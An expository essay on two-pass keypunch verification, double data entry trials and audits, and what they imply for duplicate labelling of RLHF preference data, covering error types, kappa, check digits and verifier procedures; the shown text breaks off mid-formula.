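# Two-pass verification in keypunching and duplicate labelling of AI training data

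## Copying, judging and the kinds of error in each

In two-pass verification, a check on data entry, one person keys a document, a second person keys it again, and a machine compares the two results character by character. The method dates from offices that kept their records on punched cards, and present-day software still uses it under the name double data entry. Developers of AI systems use a related check, duplicate labelling, in which two or more people label the same item without seeing each other's answers. For example, they might each mark which of two chatbot answers is better. Both methods reveal mistakes through disagreements between people. How far can duplicate labelling detect errors that both people make?

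### The keypunch operator and the annotator

A punched card was a piece of stiff cardboard, 7⅜ by 3¼ inches, with 80 columns and 12 rows. The holes in each column stood for one character, so a card could hold 80 characters, such as a customer's name, an account number and a sum of money. The 80-column format came out in 1928, and according to IBM, cards of this kind held most of the world's stored data for almost half a century.

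A keypunch operator typed the contents of paper forms on a keyboard, and each keystroke punched one column of a card and moved the card along to the next. The operator's task was "following written copy", according to the wartime US Army job description in Strictly GI's *Key Punch Machine Operator (272) Enlisted Personnel*. The operator was not responsible for whether the figures on the form were true. Columbia University Computing History's *The IBM 026 Key Punch* reports that an expert with a well-prepared machine could punch 200 cards an hour. Employers regarded this as clerical work, and most of the people who did it were women, as the Computer History Museum's *The Punched Card's Pedigree* notes. Where errors could have serious consequences, such as in banks and the military, a second operator keyed the forms again on a verifier, a machine that compared the new keystrokes with the holes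 already in the card. My Next Move's *Data Entry Keyers*, a profile of the present-day job, still lists re-entering data to detect errors among the duties.

An annotator is a person paid by a company or research team to label data. (Statistical offices say "coder", and researchers who study preferences say "rater".) *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) counts three sorts of task as annotation: labelling proper, such as drawing a box around each person in a photograph; evaluation, such as scoring an essay or choosing the better of two AI answers; and producing new material, such as captions for a video. Annotators work from written instructions, which can be long. For preference work, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, and puts the price of a smaller data contract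 at about $500,000. At such prices, paying for every label twice needs to be justified.

### From one preference to a chatbot

In February 2025 Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote about a goldfish that dreams of endless wonders in a small round bowl, the other about a goldfish whose three-second memory makes every lap feel new. Suppose an annotator reads both and picks the second. The prompt, the two poems and the annotator's choice make up a preference pair. In some early projects annotators rated their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one answer to strongly favouring the other, but the developers reduced each rating to which answer was preferred before training.

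The developer collects many such pairs and uses them to train a reward model. This is usually a language model adapted to give any answer a single score, with higher scores for the sort of answer that annotators chose. The chatbot then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

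According to Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023), the reward model learns patterns in the annotators' preferences and "can then automate preference decisions". A wrong digit on a card spoils one record, but if annotators regularly prefer something they should not, the reward model can learn the pattern and apply it to answers that no annotator ever sees. AI models now supply some of the preference data, and academic researchers find that it performs about as well as human data, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preferences as a competitive advantage.

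### Slips, individual biases and shared errors

A slip is a chance error. A keypunch operator sees a 4 on the form and means to type it, but hits the 5. An annotator means to choose the left-hand answer but clicks the right-hand one, or loses concentration late in the day. Several of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed about labelling projects attributed errors to fatigue. A second person is unlikely to make the same slip on the same item, so comparing the two results usually reveals the error.

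An individual bias is an error that one person makes consistently and others do not. Suppose an operator misremembers a rule and punches a zero wherever the age on a form is blank, when the rule is to skip the column. If that operator keyed the same forms again, the zeros would recur and the comparison would show no mismatch. Snap Surveys' *Verifying data entry*, a guide for users of survey software, advises against letting operators verify their own input because they often repeat their own mistakes. In labelling, an annotator may judge the mood of customer reviews by keywords and mark every review containing "great" as positive, including "great, it broke on day two". A colleague who reads the whole sentence will repeatedly disagree about such reviews. Each disagreement looks like a slip on its own, but the bias becomes visible when somebody tallies the errors by person. CSPro's *Errors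 in Censuses and Surveys*, a guide to census processing, suggests verifying samples from each coder to find persistent errors.

A shared error occurs when both people give the same wrong answer, whatever the cause. For example, a clerk's handwritten 1 looks like a 7, and both operators key a 7. Or two annotators compare two answers to a medical question, neither knows the correct dose, and both choose the answer with the more confident tone. In each case the two entries match, so the item passes. Harvey and colleagues note that annotators may share a misinterpretation of the concept, a flawed assumption, or a reading of an ambiguous instruction. Lambert lists tendencies in preference data that are common enough to pass easily into the finished model, including a liking for long answers, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that flatter users or endorse what they already believe.

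Whether an annotator's habit is an individual bias or a source of shared errors depends on who else labels the same items. A preference for long answers is an individual bias if the second annotator does not have it, but produces shared errors if they do. A developer therefore cannot tell from one annotator's habits whether duplicate labelling will expose them, because that depends on how common those habits are among the people who might do the second labelling.

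### Two meanings of "systematic error"

People who write about data quality use "systematic error" for both individual biases and shared errors, so statements about two-pass verification can seem to contradict each other. Columbia University Computing History explains that one operator punched a deck of cards and a second verified it "to minimize systematic errors". According to other descriptions, the method does not protect against systematic errors. Both statements are right. A second operator exposes the first one's own habits, which are the errors meant in the Columbia sentence. But changing operators does not help with the shared errors meant in the other descriptions, which any operator would be likely to make with the same document, such as misreading a 1 that looks like a 7.

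Repeating an operation independently, under the same general conditions, measures how much its results vary, according to Gosselin, Chinnappa and colleagues (1978) in *A Compendium of Methods of Error Evaluation in Censuses and Surveys*, a Statistics Canada handbook. To measure bias, they compare the results with a more reliable source. A second annotator from the same pool, with the same instructions and screen, repeats the labelling under the same general conditions.

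### Measuring agreement and settling disagreement

The simplest summary of duplicate labelling is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Its weakness is that two careless people will still agree fairly often by luck, above all when one answer is much commoner than the other. Kappa is a version that corrects for this. Suppose annotators A and B each label the same 100 chatbot answers as acceptable or harmful, with these results:

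| | B: acceptable | B: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **A: acceptable** | 85 | 5 |
| **A: harmful** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 answers, an agreement rate of 90 per cent. But each of them calls 90 of the 100 answers acceptable. Two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would both say "acceptable" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the items and both say "harmful" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent without reading a word. Kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that there could have been:

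κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. If the same 90 per cent agreement had come from two equally common labels, with 45 joint votes for each, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent and kappa 0.80. Many other corrections exist, and Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures, many of them mathematically equivalent. All of them compare annotators only with one another.

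If ten of the 85 answers that both annotators called acceptable contained dangerous advice that neither noticed, the table and every figure computed from it would stay the same. If both had spotted all ten, the agreement rate would still have been 90 per cent. Kappa would have been higher, at 0.69, but nobody could tell from a kappa of 0.44 whether harmful answers were rare or both annotators had missed some.

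To find those ten, somebody has to compare the labels with reference answers obtained by a better method than ordinary annotation, such as expert examination. Annotation teams often call these gold labels. They normally have them for only part of the data because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, nobody would need annotation if every item already had a true answer. The choice of that part matters because checks against gold labels that do not represent the whole concept will keep missing the same problems. Most of the annotation managers in the interviews still tried to reach high agreement, partly because outsiders expect it, though they acknowledged that it does not necessarily imply correct labels.

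In adjudication, a third person settles the items on which two annotators disagree. An adjudicator who receives only the disputed items never sees an item that both annotators gave the same wrong label.

In independent verification, the second person works without seeing the first answer. CSPro's *Verify Data*, a manual page for census software, describes a strict version for keying. Each field appears blank to the second operator, even though the file already holds the first value. If the two values differ, a message appears and the operator keys the field again, still without seeing the stored value. The stored value stays if the new entry matches it, and is replaced if the operator repeats their own previous entry, without a third person taking part. In dependent verification, the second person sees the first answer and decides whether to change it, as a supervisor does when reviewing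 finished labels and correcting those that seem wrong. Because the first answer can sway the second, their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right.

### Having a document to check against

When two keyings differ, they can be checked against the source document. IPUMS USA, a collection of US census data, includes cases that two different operators entered. Research assistants located the discrepancies, checked them against microfilm of the original census forms and corrected them. The form itself may be wrong, because a respondent can give a false age or an interviewer can write down the wrong one. But anyone with the microfilm can tell whether the copy matches the form, unless the handwriting is hard to read.

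Judging is harder to check than copying. The CSPro guide distinguishes miskeys, which are copying errors, from miscodes, which arise when a clerk has to assign an answer to a category. *Data Processing and Statistical Adjustment* (Orlowski, Hubbard and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a telephone survey that asks people whether they are better or worse off than a year ago, and why. "Higher interest rates" can be a reason for either answer, since they help savers and hurt borrowers, so the coder must work out from the rest of the response which code applies. The right code is the one that matches what the respondent meant, but two coders can read every word correctly and both choose the wrong one.

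A preference label often has no clear right answer to be checked against. Lambert contrasts the question of which goldfish poem is better with the question of who is president of the United States, which does have one. The label records only that one answer was better than the other, not that it was correct, so an annotator who picks the less wrong of two wrong answers has done the job properly.

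Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether such a label can be mistaken depends on what the developer wants from it. Annotators may be standing in for the system's designers, whose own judgement is then the reference answer and who are free to overrule anyone who departs from it. Or annotators may be supplying evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true. In either case two annotators can both be wrong, and Coyne accepts agreement as a sensible check. But a developer may instead want to learn the spread of opinion in a population, or may give a representative group some authority to decide how a chatbot should behave. Disagreement then does not indicate a mistake, and Coyne considers agreement measures inappropriate.

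A single preference pair can mix these purposes. An annotator comparing two medical answers weighs their tone, which is a matter of taste, against their doses, one of which may be wrong. If two annotators both choose the friendlier answer and its dose is wrong, they may be reporting their preference accurately, but their labels can still train the reward model to favour an error.

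## How keypunch departments verified cards

Whenever two keyings differed, the procedure in a keypunch department sent somebody back to the source document.

### From the form to the first card

IBM's *Data Entry Marketing Guide*, a confidential 1969 handbook for salesmen trying to replace keypunches with more expensive equipment, includes the job of processing stock-withdrawal slips, the forms on which storekeepers recorded parts as they issued them. The warehouse added up each batch of slips and sent it by internal post. A control clerk logged it in, and it waited on a shelf until a senior operator handed it out. About twenty steps separated the original transaction from the computer, only two of them keying, and the whole process took from several days to several weeks.

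The operator first finds the sheet that lists what to punch in each column for these slips. The quantity issued, for example, goes in columns 70 to 75, and the date of issue goes in columns 76 to 80. After the last slip, the operator punches a batch control card with the number of items, the total quantity and the total value, and puts it at the front of the deck.

The usual estimate of an operator's working speed was 8,000 keystrokes an hour. IBM told its salesmen that error rates varied widely from one customer to another, but that operators consistently caught about five in six of their own errors. It offered no data for that figure. On the keypunches then in use, even an error the operator noticed spoiled the card. The operator ejected it, had the machine copy its correct columns onto a new card, keyed the right character and carried on, and later had to pick the spoiled card out of the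 stack.

The second keying was meant to catch the one error in six that the first operator didn't notice. In a simulation of operators working at screens, IBM assumed one noticed error in every 266 characters. If one error goes unnoticed for every five that are noticed, an operator leaves an error in about every 1,330 characters, or six an hour at the usual speed, though this is only a rough estimate. People can often feel that a finger has gone to the wrong key, whereas misreading a figure feels the same as reading it correctly. The remaining errors therefore probably included a larger share of misreadings, which a second operator is more likely to repeat.

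### At the verifier

The second operator loaded the punched cards into a verifier and keyed the same slips again. The IBM 056 verifier was the companion of the 024 and 026 keypunches, which IBM announced in 1949. It looked like a keypunch, but it had sensing pins where a keypunch had punches. If the holes in a column matched the key the operator pressed, the card moved to the next column; otherwise it stopped and a red light came on.

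If the slip shows a 4 but the first operator punched a 5, the card stops when the second operator keys 4. The verifier allows two more tries. If neither matches the holes, it cuts a notch in the top edge of the card above the mismatched column, and the operator goes on to the remaining columns.

If every column matched, the card got a different mark, a notch in its right-hand edge, as Columbia University Computing History describes. According to IBM's *Card Verifier Type 56* (1952), a manual for maintenance engineers, the machine cut this notch after column 80 and then fed the next card automatically. It did not notch a card that contained an error. A card without the notch was easy to spot in a squared-up deck.

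An operator then repunched the faulty cards. The keypunch copied each one up to the notched column, the operator keyed the right character from the slip, and the machine copied the rest. Because repunching could introduce a new error, the replacement card went through the verifier too.

All this relied on a well-adjusted machine. IBM warned its engineers that a badly set screw could stop the verifier from cutting error notches or make it cut them in the wrong place. The 059 verifier, which accompanied the 029 keypunch of 1964, kept essentially the same procedure but read the holes with light instead of pins. It was much quieter, and some operators missed the thump that had confirmed each keystroke.

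### Correction on the IBM 129

The IBM 129, introduced with the System/370 computers, could both punch and verify cards, depending on a switch setting. According to IBM's *129 Card Data Recorder/Machine Description* (1971), it held a full card of 80 characters in electronic memory and punched nothing until the operator had finished the record. An operator who noticed a mistake could backspace and type over it, so the mistake no longer wasted a card.

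The machine now verified a card by reading it into memory and comparing the new keystrokes with the stored characters. If a keystroke didn't match, the operator pressed a reset key and tried again. After a second mismatch, the operator reset the machine again, and the third keystroke replaced the stored character. The operator then had to key the new character once more to confirm it, or the machine would lock at the end of the field. After the last column, the operator inserted a blank card and the machine punched a corrected copy.

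The IBM 129 marked cards in column 81, just beyond the data. It punched two holes there in a card that had matched throughout and one in a corrected copy. It punched none there in the faulty original, which the operator could throw away.

This saved a trip back to the keypunch, but it also removed a check. With the 056, somebody had to look at the slip again to repunch the card, and the new card then went through verification. With the 129, the second operator could overrule the first and confirm the decision alone. Keying the character again would catch a typing error, but an operator who always read a certain clerk's 1 as a 7 could replace a correct 1 with a 7 and then confirm it.

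### When the operator tried again

It made sense to allow more than one try because, if both operators slip equally often, about half of the stops happen on correct cards, when the second operator hits the wrong key. A verifier that notched a card at the first mismatch would send all of these correct cards for repunching, and a few would come back with new errors.

But the second operator also learns from a stop that the first operator punched something different. This makes little difference when the slip clearly shows a 4, but it matters when the mark could be a 1 or a 7, because then there is an obvious alternative to try. Suppose the clerk meant 7 and the first operator punched 1. The second operator correctly keys 7, and the card stops. They look again, decide that they must have misread the mark, and key 1. The card moves on and gets the notch for a correct card, even though it has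 the wrong figure.

Verifier operators using the 056 were under pressure to match the first operator's entry, because no other entry would release the card without an error notch. Some learned to guess what their colleague had punched, and some departments reportedly altered their machines to allow fewer tries. The 129 let an operator who persisted replace the first entry with a third keystroke. But backspacing after a mismatch cleared the error before that keystroke, so the operator could also keep trying any number of times.

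The verifier did not completely hide the first operator's entries. On an IBM 129, the second operator could see as many as 77 of the card's 80 columns during verification, though IBM noted that this might require sitting awkwardly. Many keypunches also printed each character along the top of the card. CSPro's census software is stricter because it leaves the field blank on the second operator's screen.

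So the check started out independent but could become partly dependent at the characters that were hardest to read. It is hard to tell how often this happened, because a card that passed on the third try carried the same notch as one that passed on the first. The 129 could count the characters that verifiers replaced, but it kept no separate count of the times they switched to the character already punched. A labelling team that asks annotators to reconsider after a disagreement runs the same risk and can measure the effect only if it keeps their first answers.

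### What the second keying cost

IBM's guide includes the costs of a customer that processed 70,000 sales invoices a week. Those invoices made up 90 per cent of its keypunch work, and a few small jobs made up the rest. The department had 17 keypunches and 12 verifiers, with one operator for each machine. The costs, which are evidently monthly, divide as follows:

| | Punching | Verifying |
|---|---|---|
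| Machines and operators | 17 | 12 |
| Machine rental | $836 | $696 |
| Wages, at $450 each | $7,650 | $5,400 |
| Cards, and copying them to tape | $731 | – |
| **Total** | **$9,217** | **$6,096** |

Verification therefore took about 40 per cent of the $15,313 total, nearly all of it in wages. If operators noticed five in six of their own errors, the department was spending this money to find the remaining sixth.

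Twelve verifiers could keep up with 17 keypunches partly because verifying was faster. IBM said verifier operators worked more confidently because a wrong keystroke would stop the card without spoiling it. Departments also set verifiers to skip some columns.

The operators at this customer cost the same whether they punched or verified. A second customer had 24 keypunches, 20 verifiers and 76 operators, who worked in three shifts at two sites and used 1.3 million cards a month. IBM put these operators' wages at $690 a month each, though this figure may not cover the same things as the first customer's. Renting the verifiers cost $1,440 a month, while wages for all 76 operators came to $52,440.

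For the invoice job in 1969, the salesman could propose screens connected to a computer that would check the figures by arithmetic, so a second operator would not have to key the invoices again. This would have cut the number of operators from 29 to 22, but the extra equipment and programming would have used up most of the saving. The total cost would have fallen by only about 3 per cent, to $14,809.

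### What departments keyed only once

Many departments keyed some fields only once, because they could check them another way or tolerate errors in them. One IBM customer raised its keypunch output by 42 per cent by redesigning a single job to reduce repetition, keystrokes and verification.

**Check digits.** An account number or part number can carry an extra digit at the end, calculated from the others. The 129 could be fitted with a device that repeated the calculation as the operator keyed the number. One version, called modulus 11, multiplied the digits by the weights 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, according to IBM. In the usual form of the method, the office that issues the number picks a final digit that makes the total a multiple of 11. For account 241735 the sum is:

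| Digit | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Product | 14 | 24 | 5 | 28 | 9 | 10 |

The products add up to 90. The next multiple of 11 is 99, so the check digit is 9 and the customer's full number is 2417359.

If the 1 looks like a 7 and both operators key 2477359, the two entries match and the verifier passes the card. But the third product is now 35 instead of 5, which raises the total from 99 to 129. Because 129 is not a multiple of 11, the check digit test catches the error.

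The device would also catch any single wrong digit. Such an error changes the total by the difference between the wrong digit and the right one, which is at most 9, multiplied by a weight of at most 7. Because 11 is prime, that product is never a multiple of 11. The device also catches a swap of two unequal neighbouring digits, because neighbouring weights differ by one and the swap therefore changes the total by the difference between the digits.

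The method works because the check digit is set before anyone fills in the form. It cannot detect when a clerk copies another customer's valid number onto the form, because that number also has a correct check digit. Ordinary quantities and prices cannot carry check digits, since nobody issues them in advance.

**Batch totals.** The department that sent the documents could first add up the quantities or sums of money on them, and the keypunch department or the computer could then compare its own total. Clerks also added up figures whose sum meant nothing, such as the slips' serial numbers, purely as a check, and this sum is called a hash total. In an example that IBM prepared for a customer, the total of the slip numbers in a batch was off by 18, which would happen if slip 23457 were keyed as 23475. The total could not be used to tell which slip was wrong, so the operator had to go back through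 the entries or give a printed list to the control clerks.

A batch total can also reveal a misreading that two operators share, if the person who added up the documents read the figure correctly. That person was often closer to the source and might know the clerk's handwriting. But the batch still balances if one quantity is 6 too high and another is 6 too low.

Before the cards updated any records, a computer program could test them in what programmers called an edit run. The program could check that a field contained only digits, that a value lay within limits, or that a part number appeared in a table. In one of IBM's examples, the computer rejects a 21 in the space for the month. For invoices, the program could multiply the quantity by the unit price and compare the result with the amount the clerk had written. Because the three figures had to agree, this check would normally catch a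 misreading of one of them, even one that every operator would have made.

The drawback was that the form might be back in a filing cabinet by the time the edit run found an error. IBM described a magazine publisher with errors in 15 per cent of its transactions, including misspelled cities and wrong addresses as well as keying errors. About 80 per cent of its input costs went on finding the original documents, making corrections and resubmitting the rejected items. Where errors were common or late discovery was expensive, IBM accepted that it could be better to key the field twice.

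Some departments proofread names and other text by reading a printout against the source documents. IBM considered key verification the most complete check, but reported that customers found proofreading faster and made considerable savings with it. It recommended proofreading for data that consisted mostly of letters and where errors would do little harm. A proofreader sees the first operator's version, so proofreading is dependent verification. IBM thought some fields, such as descriptions that no program would use, needed no verification.

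### What both operators got wrong

A storekeeper who hands out 5 parts may write 50 on the slip. Both operators key 50, and the verifier notches the card as correct because it matches the slip. The batch total agrees too, since the warehouse calculated it from the same slips. An edit run will catch the error only if 50 is above the limit for that part. Otherwise, someone might find it when counting the stock.

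Characters that look alike caused a different problem. On a card, zero is a single hole in row 0, while the letter O is two holes, in rows 11 and 6. A computer treats them as different characters, but they may look identical in handwriting. An operator can assume a zero in a numeric field, but the context may not show which character is meant in a part code that mixes letters and digits. If the clerk meant the letter and both operators read it as a zero, the second keying matches the first and the wrong code passes verification. Checking it against a table of valid part codes will catch the error unless the wrong code belongs to another part.

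IBM noted that the 129 printed the letter O with a squared outline to distinguish it from zero. That helped people reading the finished card, but not the operator reading the form. To avoid confusion on the form, many people wrote zero with a stroke through it. This worked only if the writer and both operators knew which character had the stroke.

When a character remained unclear, the person who had written it was the best person to ask. A third operator would have been quicker to consult, but would have seen the same ambiguous character. In IBM's proposed system of screens, the computer would print a list of entries that the operator could not correct, and the department that had sent the documents would mark the right values on it.

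Verification could also miss an error in the instructions, because both operators followed the same sheet. The sheet for the stock slips contained rules as well as column numbers. For one date code, the operator punched the first digit if the code had four digits, a 0 if it was 001, and a 1 if it was any other three-digit code. If the typist had swapped the 1 and the 0, two careful operators would both have applied the faulty rule, and their entries would have matched on every card. If one of them had absent-mindedly punched the correct value, the verifier would have stopped, and the operators would have changed the card to match the faulty sheet.

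## Trials and audits of double data entry

IBM gave its salesmen no data on how many errors a second keying removed. Medical researchers and psychologists later collected this data, partly because a single mistyped value can change the result of a small study. Some compared the finished data with a file they knew to be correct, so they could count every remaining error, including any mistake made identically in both passes. Others compared only the two entries with each other, so they could not count the identical mistakes.

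### Students and a known correct file

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three methods of data entry. Each student entered 30 data sheets containing six types of data. One group typed the data once, and another typed it once and then compared the entries with the sheets by eye. The double-entry group typed everything twice and corrected the mismatches the computer found. The researchers knew the right value for every field, so they could also count errors a student had made both times.

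Visual checking left about 31 errors for every one left by double entry (2,958 per cent more), and was not significantly better than no checking. Two-thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, which describes how consistently a test's questions measure the same thing. Some of their values were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

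Each student did both entries, so the experiment does not test the effect of a second person. Few errors remained after the second typing, so most of the students' mistakes were probably slips. The second typing may not be the only reason so few remained, because the double-entry spreadsheet also flagged values outside the permitted range.

In a later experiment, reported in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) asked 412 students to find and correct deliberate errors in 20 data sheets that the researchers had already entered. Some students keyed the sheets again. Others compared the entries by eye, read them aloud alone, or read them aloud with a partner. Because the researchers had planted the errors, they could tell when a student missed one or typed the same wrong value. Double entry was again the most accurate method,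 but it was the slowest.

*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015) compared the same four methods with about 100 students. Visual checking left 2.4 times as many errors as double entry, and reading aloud with a partner left 4.7 times as many. Double entry took 45 per cent longer than visual checking.

One likely reason double entry's advantage over visual checking shrank from 31 times to 2.4 is that people notice a stranger's mistakes more easily than their own. Another is that some students using double entry concentrated on making the two entries match each other rather than the sheet. Keypunch operators who guessed what a colleague had punched did the same. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving the mismatches to a new person, which amounts to adjudication.

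### A second person at the keyboard

The best measurement of what a second person adds comes from Japan's register of kidney transplants. Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates between the reading aloud method*, divided 560 paper forms at random between two operators. The operators made 358 errors in 104,720 fields, or about one in 290. The researchers then tested two ways of finding those errors. One was to key the forms again. The other, common in Japan, was for one operator to read the keyed data aloud while another followed on the form. They tried each check with the original operator and with a different one, and found these shares of the errors:

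| | Same operator | Different operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Keying again** | 69.0% | 88.3% |
| **Reading aloud** | 39.9% | 59.5% |

Rekeying by the same operator missed 31 of every 100 errors, while rekeying by a different operator missed about 12. The difference of 19 measures individual bias only roughly, because two operators made all the original entries and another pair might have shared more or fewer habits.

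The 12 errors that a different operator missed matter more for duplicate labelling. Kawado and colleagues could not have found them by comparing the two entries alone, so their design could detect at least some errors made in both passes. If the second operator had erred at random, about once in 290 fields, they would almost never have made errors in the same fields as the first. Most of the missed errors therefore probably had a cause that affected both operators, such as an unclear figure on the form, unless somebody resolved a mismatch incorrectly. The 358 errors exclude any that escaped every check.

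Double entry took 74.8 hours in total, against 57.9 for reading aloud.

### Audits that compare two entries

Most projects have no correct file to compare their entries with. *Data-Entry and Verification in the Minnesota Sample*, by Block and Star, describes a project to transcribe samples of the 1850 and 1880 US censuses, in which a second operator re-entered one microfilm reel in ten. A research assistant corrected the discrepancies and tallied the errors for each variable. The total error rate was below 0.3 per cent for both censuses. The error rate for sex was 0.19 per cent in 1850 and 0.09 per cent in 1880, and for age it was 1.02 and 0.66 per cent.

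The error rate for the name of the city rose from 0.07 per cent in the 1880 data to 1.90 per cent in the 1850 data, which the project entered later. It rose because the staff changed what they counted as an error. For 1880, they did not count an error if one operator keyed "Covington" and the other "Covington Township". Ignoring such differences made it much harder to compile a list of places afterwards, so the staff counted them for 1850. Block and Star consider the higher figure more realistic.

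Dwelling numbers also had a higher error rate for 1850, at 1.49 per cent against 0.62 per cent for 1880. The 1880 forms recorded how people in a household were related, which helped operators resolve ambiguous cases consistently. The 1850 forms lacked this information, so operators had to use more judgement and differed more often.

The Minnesota tally could not include an error that both operators made, since the research assistant worked from a list of differences.

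An error rate also depends on whether researchers count fields or whole records. *Open access tools for quality-assured and efficient data entry* describes a tobacco survey of 32,945 households in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The two entries differed in an average of 0.7 per cent of the fields about individuals. Each person's record had 162 fields, so 24 per cent of these records contained at least one difference.

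The figures for one district, Ariyalur, show that the errors came in clusters. There the entries differed in about 2 per cent of fields. If those differences had fallen at random, the share of records with at least one would have been:

1 − 0.98¹⁶² ≈ 0.96

The actual share was 64 per cent, so the differences must have been concentrated in fewer records. Clusters like this can occur when a clerk skips one answer and types the next 20 in the wrong places, or when an interviewer has bad handwriting.

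*Analysis of Data Errors in Clinical Research Databases* (Goldberg, Niemierko and Turchin, 2008), an audit of databases at a medical centre, also found that errors clustered. Double entry revealed error rates from 2.3 to 26.9 per cent. Some errors were keying mistakes, and others came from misreading the original documents. The rates leave out any misreadings shared by both people entering the data.

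*Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* gives figures for four research sites where staff entered the data twice. At one site, Dioro, they found 22,479 errors in about a million values. After a supervisor confirmed and corrected the errors at each site, the reported final error rate was 0 per cent at all four. This means only that no known mismatches remained, not that the data were free of errors. With so many corrections at Dioro, the two entries probably agreed on a wrong value at least once.

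At another site, Gambissara, the initial mismatch rate was only 0.015 per cent, less than a hundredth of Dioro's. The clerks there may have been unusually careful, the forms may have been unusually clear, or the second clerk may have been able to see the first one's work, which would also make the entries match. The mismatch rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Going back to the paper

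Finding the errors that remain after double entry requires checking values on which both entries agree. The software company Target Health did this for a reproductive endocrinology trial with 124 participants, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trial Data Integrity*. Two groups of clerks keyed 229,152 values from the paper forms. Their entries differed in 950 places, mostly in text that was hard to read or contained unusual abbreviations, and the second clerk settled each difference by checking the form. Staff then compared 23,628 of the finished values with the forms and found 13 errors.

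At that rate, about 126 errors would have remained in the whole database. The estimate is uncertain because the staff chose which kinds of entry to check rather than drawing a random sample. They may also have missed some errors, as reading aloud found only 40 to 60 per cent of errors in the Japanese study. The 13 errors could include mismatches that the second clerk settled wrongly as well as errors that both clerks made. The company considered none of the 13 serious enough to affect the trial's analysis.

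*Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) compared single entry, double entry and scanning on 398 questionnaires from 200 Danish hip-replacement patients. Wherever the results differed, the researchers checked the original questionnaire twice. In 21,608 tick-box fields, they found eight errors from single entry, one from double entry and one from the scanner. Scanning could reveal an error made in both keyings, provided the scanner read the box correctly. The researchers assumed that a value was correct if all three methods agreed.

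One question asked patients to write a number from 0 to 100. In 99 of these handwritten answers, single entry produced two errors, double entry one and the scanner three. These numbers are too small to rank the methods. Still, two errors in 99 answers is about 12 times the rate for single entry of tick-box answers, so the error rate depends heavily on what people have to read.

Old books are harder still, with worn type and irregular spelling. *Measuring the Correctness of Double-Keying*, by Haaf, Wiegand and Geyken, reports that firms transcribing them by double keying usually advertise an accuracy of 99.95 to 99.98 per cent, or two to five errors in every 10,000 characters. Such figures generally rest on small samples. The researchers had a large quantity of historical German text proofread, which can reveal errors that both typists made, and the results confirmed the usual rates.

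Three comparisons of single and double entry give the following error rates, as percentages of fields:

| | Single entry | Double entry |
|---|---|---|
| Heart drug trial | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Danish tick boxes | 0.037 | 0.005 |
| Pooled medical studies | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The first row comes from Reynolds-Haertle and McBride's *Single vs. Double Data Entry in CAST* (1992). They also found that double entry took 37 per cent more time, and thought it worth the extra time. They must have checked the data against something besides the two entries, since they found errors that remained after double entry. Double entry removed about 70 per cent of the errors in the heart drug trial and nearly 90 per cent in the Danish study.

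*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reviews 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008. Its pooled figures suggest that double entry removes only half the errors, but this is weaker evidence because the review mostly compares different projects, and those that used double entry may have had more difficult forms. Garza and colleagues also warn that different ways of counting errors can change an error rate by a factor of two or more, and that some of the papers measured agreement without any correct values to compare with.

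### Is it worth keying everything twice?

Day, Fayers and Harvey asked whether double data entry was worth its cost in their 1998 article, *Double Data Entry: What Value, What Price?* A later paper by other researchers, *A quantifiable alternative to double data entry* (2000), proposes verifying only a sample of the records, much as the Minnesota project did with its reels. Sampling is cheaper and gives an estimate of the error rate, but it leaves errors in the unchecked records uncorrected.

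How much double entry matters depends partly on what the data are for. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* covers four trials of a drug against intestinal worms, in which laboratory staff counted worm eggs under a microscope. Double entry removed errors in all four, but had little effect on the estimates of how many people were infected or how well the drug worked. If a clerk types 240 eggs as 204, the patient still counts as infected. The students in the 2011 experiment had only 30 sheets each, so each mistake affected their statistics more. Scattered errors also tend to cancel out in a large average, but a cluster of errors in the same direction does not.

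### Errors that were there before the keying

Keying a document twice removes most slips, and using a different operator the second time removes many individual biases. Errors remain when both operators make the same misreading or when someone resolves a mismatch wrongly. Double entry also cannot correct mistakes in the document itself. For example, some census takers misunderstood the question about unemployment and wrote down the months a person had worked instead of the months without work.

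In medical research, far more errors can arise before keying than during it. Many studies begin with abstraction, in which somebody reads a patient's records and picks out the values the study needs. Garza and colleagues found a pooled error rate of 6.57 per cent for abstraction, more than 20 times the rate for single keying. Two people could abstract the same records separately, but abstraction involves judgement as well as copying.

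## What probability theory says about a second pass

Two people who abstract the same patient's records may write down the same wrong value by coincidence, or because something in the records misleads them both. Careful work makes coincidences very rare but does much less to prevent errors caused by misleading records.

### Coincidence

Let q be the chance that one person gets a character or an item wrong. Let c be the chance that two people who both get it wrong give the same wrong answer. If their errors have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both make the same error, so that it passes the comparison, is

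q × q × c

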